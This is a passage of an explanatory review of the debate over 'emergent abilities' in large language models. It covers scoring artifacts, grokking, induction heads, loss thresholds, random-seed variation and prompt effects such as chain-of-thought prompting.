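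Berti and colleagues also noticed irregularities in some of the edit-distance curves and criticised Schaeffer and colleagues for claiming a "qualitative" match with their formula without giving error bounds or a statistical test. The chart also covers few models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so the chart cannot show whether progress between them was gradual or sudden, a weakness shared by the evidence for sudden abilities.

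### Which scores produce jumps on BIG-Bench

Other companies' models were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for a broader test. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any reasonable scoring method, while a jump caused by scoring should appear mainly under particular methods. To find possible jumps, they divided the total change in score by the median step, a measure that BIG-Bench called breakthroughness and they called the emergence score. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods that BIG-Bench tasks used as their main measure.

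The number of jumps this method finds depends on the cut-off. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, which is strict. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which has an emergence score of only 8.5, and suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might also reasonably count. A family of models with a total rise of 50 points would pass the cut-off of 100 only if the median step from one model to the next were under half a point.

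A high emergence score is nearly impossible on a small multiple-choice test. With 100 four-option questions, luck alone typically changes the test score by about four points from one guessing model to the next, so a rise from 25% to 90% might get an emergence score of only about 16. On an exact-match test, several small models may score exactly zero. If most of the changes from one model to the next are zero, the median change is zero and the emergence score has no upper limit. Jumps are therefore more likely to get high emergence scores under exact match, whatever is happening in the models.

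Schaeffer and colleagues said that a high emergence score only suggests a jump, so they also checked the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. These appeared under 4 of the 39 scoring methods, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. This result does not depend on the cut-off. It would be more convincing if it were reported with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two methods, because if most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them even if scoring had no effect. Also, some of the other 37 methods measure things like gender bias, where there is no reason to expect a jump from failure to success.

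They also raised a statistical problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they counted about 40 scores per task and 10 model families, so a few combinations are likely to show a jump by chance. They put the total at about a million combinations, but those numbers multiply to only 88,000, and few tasks use all 40 scores. Chance could plausibly explain a jump on a task with a few dozen questions, but not GPT-3's rise to 80% on 2,000 additions.

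### Partial credit is not always gradual

Wei and colleagues had found that some jumps remained under scores that gave partial credit, which seems to be a direct counterexample. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that two common partial-credit scores are themselves steep. One is BLEU, which compares a model's text with a reference by counting matching sequences of one to four words. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for the four lengths, so the score is zero if any rate is zero. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

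If each word is right with probability p, a four-word sequence matches with probability of about p⁴. BLEU uses the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so it is roughly p^2.5. This rises more gently than the p⁵ of exact match on a five-token answer, but it is still far from a straight line. The other score, ROUGE-L-Sum, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In simulations, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

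This weakens the counterexample but does not remove it. The loss on the right answers has no such built-in steepness, yet on three of Wei and colleagues' tasks its slope changed at about the scale where the scores jumped.

For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They chose tasks on which its accuracy had jumped, and when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that this test covered only three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original score either.

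A better Brier score also does not always mean that a model is more capable. Suppose a small model picks answers at random on four-option questions but gives its pick a probability of 0.7 and the other options 0.1 each. Its Brier score will average about 1.02. A larger model that gives each option 0.25 will score 0.75, which is better, although it is no more able to identify the right answer. Wei and colleagues suggested that larger models tend to give fewer extreme probabilities. Some of the smooth improvement under the Brier score could therefore come from lower confidence rather than greater ability.

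### Making jumps appear in image models

If scoring can create jumps, researchers should be able to create them where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models, for which they knew of no earlier claims of sudden abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* explains that image researchers do not usually score models as harshly as language researchers do.

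The researchers began with autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks got larger, the average error fell smoothly. The researchers then replaced the average error with a score they had devised, the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

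Two more experiments used networks that recognise handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images improved gradually as the networks got larger. When a network got credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly, the same gradual progress looked like a jump. Testing fewer network sizes made the digit result look more abrupt.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in networks that are improving smoothly. But the researchers chose the rules and cut-offs to produce a jump, so the experiments cannot show that the same thing happened in GPT-3 or PaLM.

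### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Token edit distance is an odd way to grade arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. If each digit is one token, a model that writes 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Conversely, a model that writes 10000 instead of 9999 is off by one, but none of its digits match.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the researchers defend partial credit by arguing that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. This does not quite answer the objection, because it supports measuring how close the number is, which edit distance does not do. A better defence is that edit distance estimates how often the model gets each token right. According to the formula, that accuracy determines exact match, so edit distance can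 be useful for following a model's progress even if nobody would use it to mark an exam.

Wei's objection is more basic. He thinks exact match is the right measure of the ability and any scheme for partial credit would be arbitrary, because someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. He adds that researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure what people want.

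Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best score may depend on what people prefer, and that they know of no studies on whether people judge answers in an all-or-nothing way. They advise researchers who use exact match to include enough questions to measure low scores accurately, but do not tell them to stop using it. The two sides can agree that exact match is what a user cares about and that it rises steeply, but they disagree about whether the steep rise reveals a sudden change in the model.

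Critics have also complained that the smooth scores were chosen with hindsight. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that researchers had chosen accuracy before they knew how scores would change with model size, whereas the skeptics of emergence looked for scores that would make known jumps disappear. Another replied that giving credit for nearly right answers is a natural idea, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look smooth under edit distance and the Brier score. Checking that prediction would test the complaint, since the prediction applies to models and tasks that nobody had seen when the scores were chosen.

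The all-or-nothing view matters for dangerous abilities too. A third commenter observed that an AI that could design 90% of a pathogen might be harmless, while one that could design all of it would be a catastrophe. The commenter saw this as a reason to look for gradual measures, which might give some warning before a model could complete the task.

### Steep, but perhaps foreseeable

The argument mainly weakens the claim that abilities appear sharply. Exact match scores on long answers should rise steeply even when a model is improving smoothly, so a steep curve does not prove that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models. They also accepted that the power law might bend in some cases, which would produce a real jump. Stanford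 HAI was less cautious and put the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" above part of its account.

Wei points to tasks where scores get worse over several model sizes before rising sharply, a pattern that is hard to fit into their explanation. Under the formula, exact match can fall only if the model's chance of getting each token right also falls, so smooth progress combined with a harsh score cannot produce it.

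Unpredictability is a separate matter, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats Schaeffer and colleagues' paper as mainly a claim about it, in which a jump no longer counts as emergent if a continuous score makes it predictable. In the table, the three smaller models have losses of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. A forecaster who assumed that the loss would keep halving would predict scores of 37% and 61% for the two larger models. But if each further tenfold increase in size reduced the loss by only a quarter, the scores would be 22% and 32%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from existing models and did not make such a forecast. Their results show that the smaller models' outputs contained useful information, but not that anyone could have used it to predict how well the next model would do.

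Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy from a smoother score, though he thought it would be very valuable to do so. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that abilities remain unpredictable in that the paper does not explain which scores will suddenly improve, or when. Barak adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows in advance which simpler steps the model has to get right, so a developer who could predict a new model's loss exactly might still not know which new tasks it would solve.

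*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not others, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during training.

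## The case that some skills are learned abruptly in training

Researchers have found several cases where a model improves abruptly even on a gradual score, so scoring cannot be the whole explanation for the jumps. Most of these cases come from following a model through its training, or from training the same small model many times, so they depend less on comparisons between a few finished models.

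### Abrupt learning beneath a smooth loss curve

Induction heads are one of the best-known cases. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings in information from earlier tokens to help predict the next one. An induction head finds where the current token appeared earlier and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a story mentions "Ngozi Okafor" and later repeats "Ngozi", the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next, even if that name never appeared in the training text.

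In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that induction heads form within a short period early in training. To measure how much a model gained from having more text, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gain grew sharply in the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. Both measures are based on loss, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have produced the change.

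The way these heads work suggests why the change is abrupt. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. Neither head is much use for this purpose alone, so the model gains little until it has both. One-layer models cannot form the pair, and they showed no abrupt change. When the researchers switched off the heads in small models, the ability weakened. For larger models, their evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

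Grokking, another abrupt change, happens much later in training. Power and colleagues discovered it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the networks first fitted the training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to answer the new ones correctly.

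In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the internal workings of such a network and found that the parts that carry out the correct method had formed gradually before the test score jumped. A smoother measure of progress was therefore possible, but constructing it required knowing in advance which method the network would learn. Grokking also occurs on tasks other than sums. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Abramov and others produced it on questions that require a model to combine several real-world facts.

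If models learn skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, and that it learns each one all at once, starting with the most often needed. Suppose the k-th skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed. After the model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

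1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

This is a power law. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the loss is also a power law in model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. When a model that has n skills learns another, it removes only about α/n of the remaining avoidable loss, where α is the power-law exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' fitted exponent of 0.076, a model with a thousand skills would remove less than one part in ten thousand. That drop would be too small to notice on a loss curve, but the model could go from failing to passing a test that required exactly that skill.

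Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of many separate puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned individual puzzles abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models was mixed. Among the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply from one model size to another, while on others it fell gradually, perhaps because several skills contributed. Their theory shows that sudden learning is compatible with a smooth loss curve, but it doesn't establish that language ability divides into separate skills like the puzzles.

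### A threshold in pre-training loss

If loss reflects how much a model has learned, it may be a better guide to when abilities appear than the number of parameters. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of tasks. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

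Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the 12 sets, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four sets.

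To check whether the scoring had created the threshold, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the right option, and the bend in the curve remained. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model can approach that score just by becoming less confident in its guesses, which is a good reply to the claim that a better Brier score reveals hidden progress on multiple-choice tests.

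The reply does not cover the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match, so harsh scoring could still explain the flat stretch in those scores. Scores on all four sets rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the evidence supports a point at which improvement starts rather than a leap from failure to mastery.

Du and colleagues thought that the four sets had a threshold because they were harder. They noted that the reading-comprehension set RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, yet models improved on it from the start. The question format is therefore unlikely to be the only reason MMLU scores stayed flat. They also suggested a link to grokking. A language model is usually far from fitting its whole training text, but it may already have fitted some patterns in it, such as addition.

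Their findings also help to explain why the size at which an ability appears varies so much. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that a larger model cannot remove and N₀ is a constant. If an ability appears only when the loss falls below η, the model needs more than

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Training on more text lowers the loss, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

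The figure of 2.2 applies only to their models, because the loss depends on the training text and on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* had reported a similar figure, about 2.08, for its breakthrough tasks. Its models were trained on different text and used a different tokenizer, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

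### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability even when two models share a tokenizer and are tested on the same text. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found this when they adapted Llama 2, a mainly English model from Meta, to other languages. They continued training one copy of the 13-billion-parameter version on Basque text alone and another on a mixture that was 20% English.

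The two copies predicted Basque text about equally well, with a perplexity of 2.79 for the Basque-only copy and 2.82 for the mixed one. But on multiple-choice questions in Basque, the score rose from 29.5% before the extra training to 35.2% for the Basque-only copy and 42.5% for the mixed copy. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, the mixed copy's score suddenly rose by 8 points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the Basque-only copy never made a similar gain.

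To find out why, Elhady and colleagues made a test that used very little language. Each prompt showed a few examples, such as "12, 90, 47: 90", from which the model had to infer that it should pick the largest number. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Basque-only copy's score fell almost to zero within the first few steps of training. It ended at 20%, compared with 43% for the mixed copy and 45% for the original model. The Basque-only copy had learned Basque but lost much of its ability to infer a task from examples, which the exam questions also required.

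Including English for only the first tenth of training prevented nearly all of the loss. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% with this method. The first few steps therefore determined whether scores would rise thousands of steps later, although the model's prediction error on Basque text did not reflect this.

This result limits Du and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. They trained their models from scratch on one fixed mixture of text, while Elhady and colleagues changed the mixture partway through training. The effect was also much smaller in Llama 3.1, a later model that already did fairly well in Basque. It scored 55.8% with English in the mixture and 54.8% without.

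### Thresholds set by limited capacity

It is hard to know exactly what a model had the chance to learn from ordinary training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, avoided this by inventing 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They mixed short biographies of these people with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. To test the models, they asked them to complete sentences about the invented people.

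When biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, small models remembered almost none of the facts in them. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60%. With a larger share of biographies, this rise came at a smaller model size. Raising the share while keeping model size fixed produced a similar jump. In a version with 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies were 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies were 40%.

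More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on 16 times as much text, 20% of it biographies, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing from them.

They explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack that is too small for everything. Training lowers the loss most if each bit of the model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss furthest. Suppose that devoting capacity M to web text brings the loss on it down to A/M^α above its minimum. In simplified form, the benefit of one more unit of capacity is then

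αA/M^(α+1) for web text, and c × r for biographies

where r is the share of biographies in the text and c is a constant. The benefit for web text shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. The benefit for biographies stays the same, because every invented fact appears equally often. A small model does best by ignoring the biographies. Once the model is large enough for the two benefits to be equal, further capacity is better spent on biographies, and this applies to nearly all of them at once.

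The jumps are therefore sharp but predictable. The theory implies that the share of biographies needed in the training data falls as a power law in model size, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this with their invented people and with real facts from Wikipedia. The theory also suggests removing some of the biographies so that the remaining ones appear more often. This worked, and the model can end up remembering more people in total.

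Harsh scoring is unlikely to explain these results, because Gu and colleagues report that the jumps also appear in validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. They found a similar pattern when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line. However, their facts were unusually uniform, while real facts differ widely in how often they appear, so scores on a broad test of knowledge might still rise gradually. A single rare skill could appear suddenly, and a developer who tested a dataset on a small model might wrongly conclude that the dataset was useless for a large one.

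### Training the same model hundreds of times

Charts of emergent abilities usually show only one model of each size. But training is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026) what these charts would look like if researchers trained many models of each size with different seeds.

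They taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the models write the answer starting from the last digit, with markers to keep track of position. They trained 200 models of each size, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12.

At many sizes, models with the same design and training data fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers well and those that could hardly do it at all. Some seeds produced a sudden jump across the range of sizes, with high breakthroughness, while others produced a nearly straight line.

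Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and larger models succeed more often.

| Relative size of model | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 16 | 85% | 76.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 18 points each time the model doubles in size, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of four sizes. In most other cases, the score would rise and then fall at least once. Zhao and colleagues think this could explain some of the irregular curves in BIG-Bench.

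Their real results followed much the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of models with at least 20% accuracy and the average score of those models both rose gradually. The one exception was that successful runs appeared quite suddenly when the number of layers rose from two to three. Zhao and colleagues took three layers as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A single run that jumps at a larger size can therefore make the task seem to need a larger model than it does.

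They also checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each sum, they took the model's highest loss on any digit, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The two clusters remained. This score is stricter than an average over all the digits, but it has no cut-off that could split an evenly spread group of models in two.

On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the average score instead fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The successful models kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range of widths. Wei had pointed out that harsh scoring cannot explain why scores on some tasks get worse before they rise, but a temporary fall in the chance of success might explain it.

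Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated new training runs. They took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. Then they trained the models on mixtures of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, restarting the half-billion-parameter model 80 times for each mixture.

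When practice questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the restarted models scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10% practice questions, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that score with only 10% practice questions, although an appendix suggests that this comparison used only 20 restarts per mixture.

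The clusters also appeared in the loss on the right answers. At the 10% mixture, a split this clear would occur less than once in a thousand times if the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). But the training loss of the 80 models had a single smooth peak, so the clusters do not simply reflect some restarts going badly overall.

In a third experiment, the two clusters came from two rules that both fit the training examples. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can run" into "Can the dog run?". A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The researchers tested which rule each model had learned with sentences such as "The dog that can't swim can run", where only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Most of the six-layer models got all of these right, but some got none right. Three-layer models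 mostly scored around 70%, which suggests they applied neither rule consistently.

These experiments are good evidence that chance can determine whether a small model learns a skill, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny, and the restarted Qwen models kept most of what they had learned before. Much of the MMLU effect also concerned answer format, because guessing gets 25% and the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to reply with one of the options. The results do not show that a second training run of GPT-3 might have failed at arithmetic.

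### Gradual curves across thousands of models

The broadest evidence against sudden jumps comes from Sun and Wang, who found gradual curves on 12 benchmarks. They argued that most claims of emergence rested on a few famous models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that tested openly available models with the same software. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and the other 4,569 models on six harder ones.

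Scores levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Above 84 billion, scores on three of the harder benchmarks fell. Sun and Wang called the overall pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

The second version of the leaderboard listed 4,576 models when it closed to new entries in March 2025, so these curves are unlikely to depend on a few unusual ones. The results are also fairly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the leaderboard's operators used a public version of a standard testing program and did not allow anyone to change a result once it was published.

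There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation of abrupt learning. Sun and Wang used a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data, so it would tend to make an abrupt jump look gradual. Many entries were also fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so the thousands of entries represent far fewer separate pre-training runs.

Most importantly, an average can rise gradually even if every individual run jumps, as in the invented table above. This can happen because whether a run succeeds depends partly on chance, and successful runs become more common as models grow. It can also happen because developers use different training text. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that models will learn a skill at a smaller size if their training text contains more examples of it.

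The gradual curve is useful to someone who wants to know how well models of a certain size do on average. It is less useful to a developer about to train one very large model. At the largest size in the table, the average score is 76.5%, but each model scores either 90% or zero, so the average won't match the score the developer's model gets.

The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible, but they do not settle which account fits the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported. The most direct check would be to train several models at each of many closely spaced sizes, keeping the data the same and changing only the random seed. This would be very expensive at the sizes where those jumps appeared.

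### What would count as a change inside the model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a chart of test scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent in the scientific sense. In physics and biology, they say, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description is enough to predict what it will do. For example, engineers can describe the flow of water by its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. This definition does not require the change to be sudden.

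Krakauer and colleagues would want researchers to identify a few variables inside a language model that explain the ability without reference to the individual weights. They also doubt the comparison with physical changes such as water boiling, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" covers billions of parameters and a vast, varied body of text.

They give the example of a computer program that fails until a programmer adds the last missing piece. They would not call its sudden success emergence. This is a fair point about the scientific meaning of the word, but it matters less to someone testing a model for dangerous abilities, since a program that has just started to work can do something it could not do the day before.

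By their standard, most of the evidence for abrupt learning is incomplete. Du and colleagues located a threshold without looking inside their models, and Zhao and colleagues identified two clusters without showing how the successful models did the sums. Gu and colleagues explained when a model benefits from storing facts, but not how it stores them. Induction heads and the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered come closer to meeting the standard, because in both cases researchers can describe the method the model uses.

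Krakauer and colleagues point to Chen and others (2023), who found that a language model's loss dropped sharply at the same time as an internal structure for syntax appeared. They are more cautious about OthelloGPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board. Another analysis suggested that this picture was a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues thought the evidence that the model used the picture to choose its moves was weak.

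## The case that the ability was there and the prompt did not bring it out

A model that scores no better than chance on a test may still be able to do the task. The prompt may have confused it, or the test may have required answers in a format it handles badly. A steep rise in scores could then mark the size at which models become able to handle the prompt and answer format, rather than when they gain the ability the test was meant to measure.

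### Why a success proves more than a failure

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented at length with GPT-3 in 2020, wrote on Twitter, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, reproduces the post. When GPT-3 failed at something, Branwen could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that the user was at fault. Much of this experience came from poems, puns and parodies, which Branwen collected on a page called *GPT 3*. Such writing has no answer key, so it is easier to be satisfied with the result.

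A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token, so in the earlier example of 47 + 85 it would write 122 every time. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it, so it would write the right answer, 132, in about 29% of attempts. Ten attempts would have a 97% chance of including it at least once.

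A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online forum discussion, complained that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's stupidity depended on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 might always answer a prompt wrongly, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. Part of that success would come from the ranking, though, because several attempts are only useful if someone, or the model itself, can tell which answer is right.

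### Competence and performance

Linguists make a similar distinction between competence and performance, associated with Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Someone who knows English grammar may still lose track of a long sentence when tired.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains that psychologists who study children face the same problem. Babies of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, although they cannot yet talk. A test that required them to say the word would miss what they understand. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Using longer numbers in an addition test makes the arithmetic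 itself harder, while turning the sums into stories about shopping changes the task demands, even if the arithmetic is no harder.

The distinction between competence and performance is controversial for language models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, discuss an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir. A person can correct a grammatical slip with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities for the same text every time, so Katzir argued that its mistakes directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance is how it responds to a question. A model could therefore have the information but fail to use it in an answer.

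Katzir is right that running the same model again on the same text changes nothing, but a different prompt is different text. A prompt that leads the model to write out its reasoning also gives it more computation. The extra computation can make a large difference in arithmetic, at least, though Katzir was writing about grammar.

### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The best-known example is in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). They gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions. With an ordinary prompt and no solved examples, it got 17.7% right on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps, and 10.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the same model's scores to 78.7% and 40.7%.

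The model first wrote its reasoning, and the software then put that reasoning into a second prompt ending with words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Eight solved examples without reasoning helped much less than the added sentence, raising the scores to 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight examples with worked reasoning raised them the most, to 93.0% and 48.7%.

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different wordings on MultiArith, and the table shows some of the results.

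| Added text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| None | 17.7% |

Wordings that encouraged reasoning raised the score, while irrelevant or misleading ones made little difference or lowered it. Small changes to a helpful wording could also matter a lot. For example, leaving out "step by step" lowered the score by 21 points.

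The model's parameters did not change, so the sentence cannot have taught it arithmetic. But the experiment shows only that the model could solve these problems when it had room to work them out, not that it could answer them straight away. As one might expect, the sentence did not help on two sets of arithmetic problems that need only one step. On a test of common sense it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes named several options when it was supposed to choose one.

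Some of the reported gains came from the way the software collected answers. One test asked whether a coin would still be heads up after a series of flips, so guessing would get about half the questions right. The ordinary prompt scored 12.8%, and the step-by-step prompt scored 91.4%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the final words of both prompts to "The answer is", the scores were 53.8% and 87.8%. The ordinary prompt probably scored so low at first because the software could not read many of the replies as a yes or no. With the new ending, the step-by-step prompt still raised the score by 34 points, compared with 79 before.

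### Flat curves that begin to rise

The added sentence also changed how scores varied with model size. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models with 0.3 to 540 billion parameters. Scores on MultiArith and GSM8K stayed nearly flat as the models grew when the prompt was ordinary, but rose steeply with size in the GPT-3 and PaLM families when the sentence was added. Adding it raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

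Suzgun and others (2022) found the same change on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench. Scores that were nearly flat across model sizes under ordinary few-shot prompts began to rise with model size when the examples included a chain of thought.

The larger models were better at these tasks, but the flat curves did not show it because of the prompt. The added sentence did not help the smallest models, however, and Wei and colleagues listed this technique as an emergent ability that first appears in the largest GPT-3 model. A poor prompt can therefore explain why the large models had been failing, but not why the small models still failed with a good one. The small models may have lacked the ability or needed a different kind of help.

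### Asking for a judgement, or reading the probabilities

Researchers can help a small model show an ability by measuring the probabilities it gives to words instead of asking it questions. For example, they can give it the beginning of a sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", and compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. Alternatively, they can quote those words in a prompt, ask what is most likely to come next, and look at the answer. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases.

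Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5, a family of openly available models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, decide whether an archer was more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For each task, they read the probabilities directly and also asked the models in three ways.

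Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt gave it an instruction. The models' answers agreed less with their probabilities as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. On grammar questions, models that did better than chance were more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences together than when it showed each one alone.

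These results weaken some claims about what models lack. Other researchers had asked GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and concluded from its answers that it showed a serious lack of understanding. Hu and Levy think such failures are not conclusive, since the model may have the relevant information but be unable to report it. But they did not put solved examples in their prompts, and they acknowledge that examples might have narrowed the gap.

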